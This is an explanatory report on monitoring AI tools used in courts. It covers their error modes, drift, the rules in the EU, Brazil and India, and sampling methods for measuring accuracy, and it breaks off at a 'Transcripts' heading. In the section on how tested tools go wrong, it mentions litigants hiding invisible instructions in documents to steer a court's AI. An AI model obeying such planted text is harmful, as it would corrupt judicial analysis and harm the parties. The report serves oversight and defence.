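# Monitoring AI Tools Used in Courts, and Being Able to Switch Them Off

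## What AI tools courts use, and why approval before use is not enough

Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools in their daily work. The tools transcribe recordings of hearings, translate judgments and notices, summarise case files, search case law, and check or sort incoming documents. In some countries, judges and probation officers also use software that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Usually a judge, clerk or probation officer reads the output and decides how to act on it, but an error they miss can end up in a record, an order or a sentence.

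A careful court tests a tool before adopting it, but the test measures only one version of the tool on a sample of cases. The court cannot know from that test how the tool will perform two years later, when the mix of cases has shifted, a statute has changed or the supplier has replaced the underlying software. The court therefore has to keep measuring the tool's performance, and it needs a way to stop using the tool if it starts to perform badly.

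*Deployment* is the period in which people use a tool on real cases, as opposed to building or testing it. The *provider* is the company or body that builds and supplies the tool or the model inside it, so one tool can have several providers. The *model* is the part that turns an input into an output, and developers produce it by training on data. The *deployer* is the court or justice body that uses the tool in its own work. *Drift* is a change after approval in the tool, in its inputs, or in the link between inputs and correct answers. It can make the tool's results worse. A *serious error* is one that could change a decision, a right or the record of a case if nobody caught it.

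### The tools, and what a serious error looks like

Transcription tools convert audio to text. The Irish Courts Service was moving one, the DAR AI Assistant, into a small live pilot in September 2026. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), the service first tested it on recordings from courthouses across the country because officials worried about accents and local turns of phrase. A manual check of more than 30,000 words found 585 errors. The service calls this a word error rate of 2.2% (585 in 30,000 is just under 2%, so the published figures do not quite match), and it found that poor audio reduced accuracy far more than accents did. Judges and staff will use the text to find passages in long recordings and are supposed to check what they find against the audio. At 150 spoken words a minute, a five-hour sitting runs to 45,000 words,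 and about a thousand of them would be wrong at a 2.2% error rate. Nearly all of those errors would be harmless, but a "not" missing from a witness's answer would be serious, and a word error rate counts it the same as a misspelt street name.

How much a dropped word matters depends on what people do with the text. *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, by the Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit, describes British pilots in which live transcription replaces the judge's own note-taking. A judge who has stopped taking notes has only memory and the audio to check the transcript against. The paper reports faster preparation of decisions in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber but gives no accuracy figures. In April 2026 the Law Gazette reported that the courts service would test the same tool's accuracy on Crown Court hearings. Kerala has gone beyond pilots, and in October 2025 its High Court directed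 all courts in the state to record witness depositions with a tool called Adalat AI, according to a study for the United Nations Development Programme by two Indian research organisations, DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab (2026).

People who rely on a translation often cannot check it themselves. The Superior Court of Orange County, California, translates documents into Spanish and Vietnamese with a tool it built by customising Microsoft Azure's translator. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises American state courts, notes in *Navigating AI in court translation* that the court hired certified translators to check quality and tracked the errors they found. *Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), the court's own presentation of the tool, lists legal glossaries among its training material.

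Critics say other Californian courts took less care. At least 32 county courts used a voice translation app at counters and self-help centres at various times between about 2020 and 2026, according to California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026). The app turned "DUI" (driving under the influence) into "IUD" and produced the sentence "Sting the judge to reduce a fever". This is a campaign document and gives no error rate, so it does not show how often the app failed. Legal terms are a known weak point, however. An Indian Supreme Court judge recalled, in Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’*, that software had translated "leave granted", which means permission to proceed, as approval of the litigant's time off.

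Summarising and drafting tools turn the parties' papers into summaries, memos and draft orders. Two of California's largest courts, Los Angeles and Riverside, began testing one in February 2026. *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, an investigation by the news site CalMatters republished by LAist, describes the tool, made by the company Learned Hand. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases. The company said it tests for accuracy and bias but had published no results. Such a tool may make a serious error by leaving out a party's argument, and a judge can discover the omission only by reading the original. One Los Angeles judge also feared that colleagues would "get stuck to that initial analysis" even when free to depart from it.

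Legal research tools answer a question with statutes, precedents and a summary of what they say. *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (IANS, 2026) reported in July that India's government is piloting one for judges, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant. The best-known error these tools make is citing a precedent that does not exist. It is harder to spot a real precedent that a higher court has since overruled, because the citation is accurate.

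Case sorting covers software that checks, classifies or routes filings. In Texas, a program checks whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance, and clerks rely on the result. NCSC's *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) quotes Casey Kennedy, who directs information services for the Texas courts, as saying that the program was right about 60% of the time when it arrived, improved once it began learning from each clerk's office's data, and now outperforms staff. The courts tried it on one type of case before adding others. In Europe, the Council of Europe's justice-efficiency commission (CEPEJ) included automatic sorting of cases to the right chamber in a four-country trial of a self-assessment method. Its *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the projects in that trial as generally low-risk. That seems fair when a case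 goes to the wrong chamber and comes back a day later, but a program that wrongly rejects a filing on the last day of a time limit may cause someone to lose a claim.

Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or miss a hearing. The software uses facts about the person, typically including age and criminal record, to produce a number or a category. Probation officers quote it in their advice, and judges weigh it when they decide on custody, sentence or release. One analysis that LAist mentions found that COMPAS, a tool used in the United States, was more likely to label Black people as at risk than white people with similar records. In the Netherlands, the probation service used a tool called OxRec with errors for years. A wrong score doesn't look unusual, but it can keep a person locked up if it is too high or put someone else in danger if it is too low.

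The kinds of tools also overlap. British probation officers use an AI tool that drafts notes from recorded interviews. According to the Justice AI Unit's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, those notes are one of several inputs to pre-sentence reports. A transcription error can therefore pass from the notes into the report and reach a sentencing judge.

### How a tested tool goes wrong

Approval is often not a single, clear event. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that Indian courts used "pilot" for anything short of full-scale use, from trial logins to work in assigned courtrooms, and that some pilots ran for months with no agreed end. In Los Angeles, a court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing took place on motions that judges had already decided, but the contract allows testing on live cases. For monitoring purposes, a tool is in deployment from its first live case, whatever the court calls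 the arrangement.

After approval, the cases a tool handles can change. In Texas, the same product went from 60% accuracy to better than staff as the data behind it changed, so accuracy depends on the documents as well as the tool. It can just as easily fall. A court that extends a tool from civil motions to criminal ones, as the Los Angeles contract envisages, is using it on material that the civil test never covered. The Irish service has a separate project to modernise courtroom sound, which will probably help, but the test results will then describe a kind of recording that the courts no longer make. Parties also adapt. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) warn of litigants who hide instructions in invisible text inside a document to steer a court's AI analysis of it.

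The law or people's behaviour can also change, so that the same input needs a different answer. A research tool that described a statute correctly in March will describe it wrongly in April if parliament has amended the statute and nobody has updated the tool's sources. Orange County had a similar problem with EVA, a chatbot that answers staff questions from the court's written procedures. According to NCSC, the project revealed that many of those procedures were out of date or inconsistent. Risk scores can also go out of date, but more slowly. They are based on how people's characteristics related to their later conduct in the past. If policing, drug treatment or supervision changes, the same person gets the same score even though the true rate of reoffending among similar people has changed.

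Staff behaviour matters as much as defendants' behaviour. In Texas, staff spent less time reviewing the software's output as it improved. That was a sensible use of their time, but it also means that more errors would get through before anyone noticed a later fall in accuracy.

A tool can also change after approval because a provider changes the underlying model. Many court products are what DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab call wrappers, software layers on top of a general model that another company maintains. Learned Hand's product, for example, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If one of those companies alters its model, the product's output can change overnight even if the court and its direct supplier have done nothing. In Texas, by contrast, the courts own and control the servers, and the supplier does not take the models away for its own product training. These models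 still change, however, because they learn from clerks' data.

DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab use "model drift" to mean gradual decay, in which a model trained on historical data fits current patterns less and less well. This report also uses the term for changes caused by replacing a model, which may be sudden and involve no decay. Statistical tests can detect some changes of both kinds.

None of them will reliably detect a tool that was installed wrongly. Suppose a contractor swaps two values when copying a formula into the court's system, or connects a field for months to a field for years. The tool will be wrong at the same rate from the first day, so a monitor that compares this month with last month will find no change. To find the errors, somebody has to compare the live tool's output with correct answers or with the output of the version that passed the test. OxRec is an example of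 this problem.

### Off-the-shelf products and control

How likely a court is to notice or prevent a change in an AI model depends on who runs the model. In October 2025, CEPEJ surveyed its national representatives in 43 member states about generative AI, which produces new text or images, and 33 states replied. Of these, 46% confirmed that their courts used generative AI. Within that group, 74% reported standard products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or DeepL, and 52% reported customised ones, so at least 26% reported both. They mentioned summarising and editorial help most often, and none mentioned using generative AI to produce numerical estimates of case outcomes. The survey counts countries, so it does not show how many judges use these products or how often, and it may well miss staff who use a chatbot without permission.

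A court that uses a standard product shares it with a great many other customers, and the provider decides when to update it and when to withdraw a version. The court can stop using the product, but it may be unable to return to the version it tested. CEPEJ prefers customised tools mainly because it fears that case data will leave the court's control and end up in training material, and that a general product without a connection to verified legal databases will invent law. It also asks for clearly defined rollback protocols before courts move on to advanced uses.

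Customising a product does not necessarily let a court keep the underlying model unchanged. Orange County's translator and Learned Hand's clerk would both count as tailored tools, and both are built on large companies' models. The 52% is therefore a poor guide to how many court systems could keep a model unchanged.

### What is particular to courts

Hospitals and banks also have to monitor their software after they install it. One way courts differ is in the consequences of an error. The Los Angeles contract covers motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after conviction. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, objected that a mistake on these motions could wrongly send someone to prison or let someone off.

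Courts also learn of their errors through the losing side. The German broadcaster DW reported on a land dispute in Andhra Pradesh in which the judge relied on four precedents that an AI tool had invented. The error surfaced only on appeal, in a case that eventually reached India's Supreme Court. In Bengaluru, a judge's 2025 ruling cited two Supreme Court judgments that did not exist, and the appellants' lawyers raised the error. Both cases had a party with the means to appeal and a lawyer who looked up the citations. Many litigants have neither. They may not know to look for AI errors, since the Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. A person who misses a hearing because an app garbled the date at the counter has no AI-assisted ruling to appeal. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that a tool works.

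Court AI tools also raise concerns about judicial independence, the principle that the government of the day must not steer judges. The Ministry of Justice built Justice Transcribe, and India's research assistant comes from the National Informatics Centre, which sits under the IT ministry. The state is a party to every prosecution, so it is awkward for a ministry to decide alone which model a criminal judge works with, or when to switch it off. CEPEJ holds that AI output must never bind judges and that they should be able to opt out of AI suggestions, but it accepts infrastructure under the control of "judicial authorities or governmental entities", which leaves this problem unresolved. Monitoring can also intrude on judges' independence, because logs of which drafts a judge accepted or rewrote help to find errors but also form a profile of the judge, a risk that CEPEJ's advisers list.

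Most courts have few people who could monitor AI tools. In India, the committees that choose the tools often consist of judges without technical training, and DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that adoption depends on individual enthusiasts, who may soon transfer or retire. In California, Orange County's court has about 1,500 employees and its own development team, so it could build tools and track their errors. Riverside's court has seven attorneys testing an AI product under a $10,000 agreement, and its chief executive told CalMatters that there were no set criteria for expanding the product's use. In Los Angeles, the judge who chairs the court's technology advisory committee learned only recently that its AI tool might be used beyond civil cases.

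## Who must monitor a court's AI tool, and what the rules require

Few courts are legally required yet to keep measuring an AI tool's performance after they approve it. The European Union has enacted such a requirement, but it will not apply to court tools until December 2027. Brazil's judiciary has one in force, and India's has drafted one. Elsewhere, courts mostly work from guidelines, which they can ignore without penalty, or from rules that require someone to check each output but not the tool's overall performance.

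### The European Union's AI Act

The monitoring duties in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to "high-risk" systems, so a court must first determine whether its tool is high-risk. Point 8 of Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, covers AI that a judicial authority, or someone acting for it, uses to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. This includes legal research assistants and programs that draft tentative rulings. CEPEJ notes in its guidelines that the Act does not ban tools covered by point 8 but subjects them to stringent requirements.

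Reoffending scores mostly fall under point 6, which covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. The Act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement authorities, which would normally include a probation service. The Act also bans any prediction of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task or a task that prepares for an assessment. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, give indexing, searching, speech processing and the translation of initial documents as examples of preparatory work. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a risk-scoring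 tool cannot qualify.

On that reading, many transcription and translation tools are not high-risk, even though a missing "not" in a transcript can change a case. Summaries are harder to classify. Summarizing a case file is preparation if the judge then reads the file, but closer to interpreting the facts if the judge doesn't. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, and the provider cannot see whether the judge will read the file. If a court uses a general product for a high-risk purpose that the provider did not intend, the court takes on the provider's duties. A court that officially adopts a general chatbot for research on live cases may therefore become the provider of a high-risk system. A court that builds such a system itself also becomes its provider.

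The Act splits the monitoring of high-risk tools between the provider and the deployer, here the court. Under Article 72, the provider must run a documented monitoring system for as long as the tool is in use, collecting and analysing performance data from deployers and other sources to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 26, the court must monitor the tool in line with the provider's instructions, pass relevant information back to the provider, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the court has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use of the tool and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for AI products).

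Neither the provider nor the court can monitor the tool alone. The provider has the engineers and sees faults across all its customers, but the court has the audio, the original document and the result of the appeal, which show whether the tool was right. If the provider's instructions are thin, a court that only follows them will find few faults. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, because many appeals take longer and it may take years to prove a reoffending score wrong. A court would do better to keep the logs until the case and any appeal are over.

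Article 73 covers serious incidents, and the kind relevant to courts is a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A court that identifies one must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. The provider must report the incident to the authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the tool and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (ten if someone has died). Near misses are not covered, so nobody has to report an invented precedent that a judge spots before signing the order, even though another judge might miss the same error.

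The Act also protects judicial independence, at least on paper. A market surveillance authority may supervise the product, but it must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. Regulators will have to settle in practice how an authority could investigate a faulty drafting tool without looking at the drafts.

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An AI research assistant that a court bought in 2026 could therefore run for more than three years before any of these duties apply to it. Older guidance still gives the August 2026 date,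 so courts should plan from the current consolidated text.

### Brazil's resolution

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, already has binding rules. Its Resolution 615 of March 2025 sorts court AI by risk. High-risk tools need regular audits and continuous monitoring, and low-risk ones need periodic review to confirm that they are still low-risk. Courts register their tools on a shared national platform, Sinapses, which gives the council a wider view than any single court has. The resolution also forbids judges to base decisions on tools that predict reoffending from a person's traits or behaviour.

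### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) contain the most detailed monitoring scheme written specifically for courts, but are not yet binding. The court's AI committee published the draft on 3 June 2026 and later extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. The Hindi daily Jagran still described the rules as a draft on 24 November 2026, and the court does not appear to have finalised them since.

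The chief justice of each High Court would decide when any final regulations take effect in that court and the courts below it. The regulations may also lack legal authority. Mishra, Narain and colleagues, in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from Jawaharlal Nehru University, point out that the draft names no power under which the Supreme Court could set binding standards for High Courts, which make their own procedural rules. LiveLaw reported that the Supreme Court's association of advocates-on-record raised the same objection. If they are right, the regulations can only be a model for High Courts to adopt, and monitoring duties may differ from state to state.

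Regulation 9 requires continuous monitoring and periodic technical, legal and ethical audits of every AI system in use, and whether the court keeps a system depends on the audit findings. Monitoring would be assigned to named posts and would no longer depend on individual enthusiasts. A named officer would supervise each tool. An AI Secretariat in each High Court, under an officer of district judge rank, would employ the technical staff and run the audits. Above it, an AI Committee of judges would meet at least every three months, and a national Apex Body at the Supreme Court would set minimum standards.

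Regulation 37 requires each court to keep an AI register, a list of its approved tools. For each tool the court records:

- the approved purposes and scope of use
- the provider and, where there is one, the vendor
- the approval date and any conditions
- the impact assessments
- the audits and their outcomes
- the incidents

The court may publish the register on its website, subject to data protection, confidentiality and security. An outsider could then ask why a tool approved for civil motions is being used in criminal cases. However, the list of particulars doesn't include the model's version, and a court that doesn't record it cannot later show which version produced a faulty output. *Comments on the draft 'Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence'* (2026), by the digital rights group SFLC.in, similarly objects that the draft has no specific provisions for reviewing updates to AI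 systems. The authority in charge of each register can prescribe further particulars, so a High Court could add the version without waiting for an amendment.

Regulation 39 sets up an incident database. The draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's use, failure or wrong output causes harm, infringes a right, disrupts a court process or breaches confidentiality, or creates a substantial risk of doing so. This includes near misses that the EU's reporting duty leaves out. The supervising officer must immediately report any malfunction, error or bias with potential legal consequences. The Secretariat then starts remedial measures, informs the AI Committee, and shares the lessons with the other High Courts and the Apex Body. For example, if one High Court finds that a translation tool mistranslates a legal term, the others should hear of it before they repeat the mistake. Outside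 suppliers must also report incidents in their systems.

An incident database records errors only if people look for them. Regulation 8 requires officers to take reasonable care in verifying AI output, but it lets the responsible officer skip verification if they give written reasons, and it exempts classes of administrative tools that the Secretariat has certified as reliable. Those exemptions save a great deal of clerical work, but they also stop errors from being reported, so the database would not show that a certified tool had deteriorated. A court that uses the exemption should keep checking a random sample of the tool's output.

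In its advice on the draft, Takshashila, an Indian policy institute, suggests another signal, which is how often officers accept or override a system's output. It wants systems to log this and auditors to investigate officers who never override. Such a log would be easy to keep but ambiguous, because an officer who accepts every suggestion may be rubber-stamping or may be using a very good tool. Only checking the suggestions themselves can show which. For judges, the log would also be the kind of personal profile that worries CEPEJ's advisers.

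Under regulation 41, the Secretariat has a year from when the regulations take effect to check whether each tool that courts already use complies with them. The competent authority then decides what to do about those that don't. Mishra and colleagues object that this review tests compliance but not whether the tools work. They note that nobody has published an assessment of the objectives met, error rates or incidents for SUVAS, the Supreme Court's translation software, or for the Court's other existing tools. This criticism seems fair, because a tool can comply with the regulations and still mistranslate.

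A chief justice could probably also lengthen the one-year limit between audits. Regulation 56 allows a chief justice to relax most provisions for a particular court or system, provided the general principles still apply, and those principles include continuous monitoring but not the one-year limit. The draft has no monitoring rules for risk scores because regulation 20 bans such scores from court processes, and no chief justice can relax that ban.

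Until a High Court adopts rules of this kind, oversight in India depends on local arrangements. According to the government's Press Information Bureau, committees in the Supreme Court and High Courts oversee the quality of AI translations. Kerala's 2025 policy, which applies only to the state's district judiciary, requires those courts to record each use of an AI tool and report errors to the High Court's IT department.

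### Should courts audit their own tools?

Regulation 38 requires an "in-house" audit of every tool at least once a year. Nobody may share source code, algorithms, datasets or other architectural information with a third party "for an audit outside the Court premises". There are decent reasons for this. Court files name witnesses and contain sealed evidence, and someone who knew exactly how a filing checker works could design a document to fool it. Judges also have reason to be wary of outside auditors chosen by a ministry.

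Takshashila argues that the draft confuses confidentiality with independence. If only the body that buys and runs a system may audit it, the public has no particular reason to believe the result. Mishra and colleagues add a further conflict of interest, because committees of the Apex Body are to develop AI tools while the same hierarchy approves and audits them. An auditor who finds a serious fault would have to report it to the people who built the tool. The draft requires each High Court to publish an annual report summarising its audits and incidents, but the court writes it itself.

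How much secrecy an audit needs depends on the tool. SUVAS translates Supreme Court judgments, and the court publishes the translations on its own portal, according to the Press Information Bureau. A bilingual lawyer could compare a sample with the English originals and count the serious errors without seeing any code or confidential documents. If a tool summarises sealed case files, the auditor has to read those files, but would still mostly compare outputs with originals and would need the source code only to explain why an error occurred. Requiring every audit to be done in-house therefore sacrifices independence even where confidentiality is not at stake.

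The rule also assumes that the system sits in the courthouse. Mishra and colleagues point out that most AI systems run on cloud servers or other third-party hosting, so the material the rule is meant to keep on the premises may never have been there. They recommend infrastructure under sovereign control, and outside audits under conflict-of-interest rules and binding confidentiality agreements. Takshashila proposes security-cleared auditors who could work, where necessary, inside the controlled testing facility the draft already provides for. That would address most of the confidentiality concern, and the draft's wording may already allow it, since an outsider who works inside the courthouse takes nothing outside. But "in-house" more naturally means the court's own staff, so the committee would need to state expressly that outside auditors are allowed.

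An outside auditor cannot replace internal monitoring. If a supplier changes its model the week after an annual audit, a resulting fault could last nearly a year before the next audit. Staff who use the tool every day are much better placed to catch it. The best arrangement is probably frequent internal checks, plus an outside auditor who draws a fresh sample once a year and compares the results with what court staff reported.

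### European, UNESCO and American guidance

CEPEJ recommends independent technical audits alongside regular monitoring by the courts themselves. Its December 2025 guidelines are advisory and cover only generative AI, so they don't apply to conventional risk scores. They propose starting with pilots and moving through three phases, each with an evaluation. In the first, which includes data extraction, simple chatbots and transcription after the hearing, courts measure workload, user satisfaction and how long staff take to adapt. In the second, which includes drafting routine orders, courts run A/B tests (comparisons of work done with and without the tool), look for bias in decisions and study how people use the tool. The third, which covers case-law research and summaries for judges, requires good results from the earlier phases, separate approval for each step and a way to reverse course.

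The first-phase measures do not include accuracy. A court that followed only that list could learn that its clerks like a transcription tool but miss that the tool drops words. Elsewhere the guidelines call for rigorous evaluation of accuracy before courts move on to more sensitive functions, so a court should count errors starting with the first pilot. CEPEJ also wants courts to be able to return to their previous systems if AI does not objectively improve the service. To judge that, a court needs a record of how well it did the work before it adopted the tool.

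UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, also from December 2025, include auditability among their principles. They too are advisory, and a court would have to set a timetable and name someone responsible before the principle amounted to monitoring.

In the United States, California has a binding rule on generative AI in courts, but it stops short of requiring monitoring. Rule of court 10.430 required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025. Under that policy, people who use the output must take reasonable steps to verify it and correct errors. The rule covers judges only outside their adjudicative work, and a separate advisory standard covers adjudication. Neither requires a court to count the errors its staff correct, so many clerks could keep fixing the same mistake without anyone learning that the tool had got worse.

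### The UNDP-supported checklist

UNDP's *AI For Justice* (2026), the study of Indian courts by DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, proposes four assessments for a court that has no such system. They cover the court's readiness, the risks to rights, the tool's technical quality and, once the tool is in use, its continuing performance. The *Judicial AI Assessment Tool for Courts* turns them into workbooks. To pass the readiness stage, a court must score at least 60% and answer yes to every essential question. A high-risk tool must also score about 60% in the technical assessment. If the result of the risk assessment is "high risk with prohibition", the court should not use AI for the task.

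The monitoring workbook starts with documents. The court tells the vendor in advance that it will require access to:

- baseline measurements of the court's work without AI
- success metrics
- datasheets, which describe the data behind the tool
- model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests
- performance evaluation benchmarks
- performance logs

Vendors can write most of these themselves, but they need the court's help with the baseline. Only the court can find out how many mistakes its own typists and translators make, and it has to do so before the tool changes how they work.

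The court then agrees on a schedule of periodic assessments with its technical staff and the vendor. For each assessment, designated staff, preferably with a technical background, fill in a yes/no checklist and report to the High Court's computer committee. Courts following the workbook also plan a safety stop and decide when a model may retrain itself on user feedback. That decision matters for a tool like the Texas filing checker, which learns from clerks' data.

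The checklist gives one of two results. "Proceed" means the court is on the right track in monitoring the tool and catching errors in time. "Action Required" leads to different steps depending on who is at fault. If the vendor has to act, the court seeks a suitable response "in due time". If the court has to act, it must pause the tool until it has fixed the problem.

It is odd that, under the checklist, a gap in the court's own procedures stops the tool, while a vendor's defect that corrupts transcripts leads only to a request for a response. A court that adopts the checklist should treat serious errors alike, whoever caused them. Courts also tend to do well on yes/no questions simply by having a procedure. A court can truthfully answer that it reviews error rates every quarter while the error rate doubles, so it needs to record the figures next to its answers.

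UNDP says the assessments helped inform the Supreme Court's guidelines on AI use. But the draft regulations do not require a baseline, so the workbook is a useful supplement to them even if they become binding.

### Who watches, how often, and who is told

| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Who watches | How often | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: binding, but high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | The provider, and the court for its own use | Throughout use, with no fixed interval | The provider and the market surveillance authority |
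| Brazil, Resolution 615: binding | The court that runs the tool | Continuously for high-risk tools, periodically for low-risk ones | The National Council of Justice |
| India, draft regulations: not in force | The supervising officer and the AI Secretariat | Continuously, with an audit at least once a year | The AI Committee, other High Courts and the Apex Body, and the public through an annual report |
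| Kerala policy: binding on district courts | The court that uses the tool | At each use | The High Court's IT department |
| California, rule 10.430: binding | The person who uses the output | At each use | Nobody in particular |
| CEPEJ guidelines: advice | The court and independent auditors | At each phase, then regularly | No named recipient |
| *Judicial AI Assessment Tool for Courts*: advice | Designated court staff | On a cycle the court sets | The High Court's computer committee, and the vendor if it must act |

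## Measuring accuracy on real cases

Most rules that require a court to monitor an AI tool don't specify how. Published examples are scarce, and DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that little is typically disclosed about how the output was validated in Indian pilots of transcription and translation tools. The procedure is simple but takes a good deal of staff time. The court measures how well people did the task without the tool, defines a serious error for that task, and draws two samples of real cases, one random and one of high-stakes cases. Reviewers work out the right answers before they see the tool's. The court reports the results separately for each group and language.

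### The baseline

A court needs to know how often its staff make serious errors before it can tell whether a 4% error rate with an AI tool is an improvement or a reason for concern. Few courts know this figure, and finding it requires re-examining past decisions rather than assuming they were right. The Los Angeles Superior Court has a figure for one task. When a company that buys old debts sues and the debtor does not respond, the court can grant judgment by default if the papers meet more than a dozen requirements. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. It found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim brought too late. Another 10% should have ended in a smaller sum, and 32%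 needed corrected papers before judgment, though these groups may overlap.

A court that has already adopted a tool can take its baseline from older cases, or withhold the tool from a random share of new work. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned some of 1,559 trial judges across Pakistan to receive an AI assistant and others to receive only general training. Districts with more judges who had both the assistant and training in its use resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The trial is better evidence about speed than about errors, because appeals are a weak guide to accuracy and the other quality measures concern how judgments are written.

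It helps to measure the accuracy of the person, the tool and the two together, because a test of the tool alone doesn't show how accurate people are when they use it. Worledge and colleagues also had 66 law students review default judgment requests, half the reviews with an AI assistant and half without. Students alone were right 78% of the time about whether the claim was in time, the assistant alone 87%, and students using it 88%. The figures for whether the sum requested matched the complaint were 90%, 93% and 91%, so students using the assistant were slightly less accurate than the assistant alone.

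### Serious errors and the two samples

"An error that could change a decision, a right or the record" is too loose a definition for two clerks to apply consistently, so each task needs a written list of such errors. The Los Angeles researchers wrote their list with judges and court attorneys, and separated defects that bar judgment from those that reduce the sum or need an amendment. For transcripts, the list might include a lost or added negative, a wrong name, date or sum of money, and words attributed to the wrong speaker. For a filing checker, it would include the rejection of a valid document. The court should settle the list before anyone sees results, so that nobody is tempted to reclassify an embarrassing error as minor.

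The random sample has to come from everything the tool produced in the period, including output that nobody questioned. It will contain few of the cases that matter most. If bail hearings make up 3% of a court's hearings, a random sample of 300 will include about nine. The court therefore draws a second sample from high-stakes cases, such as those about custody, deportation or the care of children, and reports the results separately. Suppose reviewers find serious errors in 12 of 300 random cases (4%) and nine of 100 high-stakes cases (9%). The combined rate of 5.25% would be too high for the court's cases overall and too low for the high-stakes ones.

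Three hundred passages from ten hearings are much weaker evidence than one passage from each of 300 hearings, because passages from the same hearing share a microphone, a room and a few voices.

### Checking blind

Reviewers who see the tool's answer first are more likely to agree with it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), laypeople in Spain judged defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that gave wrong advice. They were less accurate when they received the advice before giving their own judgment. Wrong advice can mislead experts too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of breast X-rays in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

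So the reviewer first listens to the audio or reads the file, and writes down the answer. A second reviewer does the same independently. The usual measure of how well they agree is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewers agreed 92% of the time on one requirement in Los Angeles, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.50. Nearly all the cases met the requirement, so two reviewers who marked "satisfied" almost every time would have agreed on about 84% of cases by chance. The researchers added a third reviewer and took the majority answer. Each review took 14 minutes on average, so reviewing 300 cases three times each would take about 210 hours, or between five and six weeks of one person's time. A court without that much staff time could use one reviewer for most cases and three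 for a random sample, to check how reliable the single reviews are.

### What 300 checks can show

The serious error rate is the number of cases with at least one serious error divided by the number of cases checked. With 12 in 300 it is 4%, but another random 300 would probably give a slightly different number. Wilson's formula gives a range for the true rate, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of checks and z is 1.96 for a 95% range:

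range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.04 and n = 300, the range is about 2.3% to 6.9%. In a court that uses the tool in 10,000 cases a year, that means between about 230 and 690 cases with a serious error. Halving the width of the range takes roughly four times as many checks. For example, 48 errors in 1,200 checks give a range of 3.0% to 5.3%.

A tool may make serious errors even if a court finds none in a sample of cases. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in 300 cases is (1 − p)^300. That chance is still about 5% when p is 1%, so a court that finds none can rule out rates much above 1% but not 1% itself. Dividing three by the number of cases checked gives a quick estimate of the upper limit.

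Comparisons need even larger samples. The Los Angeles baseline of 4% comes from 188 cases, so its range is roughly 2% to 8%. A court would need to check about 1,100 cases with a tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of showing that the tool had cut a 4% error rate to 2%. Small courts could pool their samples if they use the same version of the tool and the same list of serious errors. These ranges don't account for reviewers' mistakes.

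### Results by group and language

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that average performance can hide a decline among particular groups of patients. The same can happen with groups of court cases. Suppose the 300 cases are 270 Spanish translations and 30 Vietnamese ones, and reviewers find serious errors in six of each. The overall error rate is 4%, but the rate is 2.2% for Spanish and 20% for Vietnamese. Even with only 30 checks, the range for Vietnamese starts at nearly 10%. If reviewers had found no errors in those 30, the true rate could still have been about 10%. A court should therefore set a minimum number of checks for each language, and weight the results by each language's share of the work when calculating the overall rate.

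Courts can also test for bias cheaply, without data on anyone's ethnicity. Worledge and colleagues took 155 case files, replaced the defendant's name with names typical of different ethnic groups and sexes, and ran the assistant on each version. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The test covers only names, but an address or a pattern of purchases can also point to a person's background.

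### Transcripts

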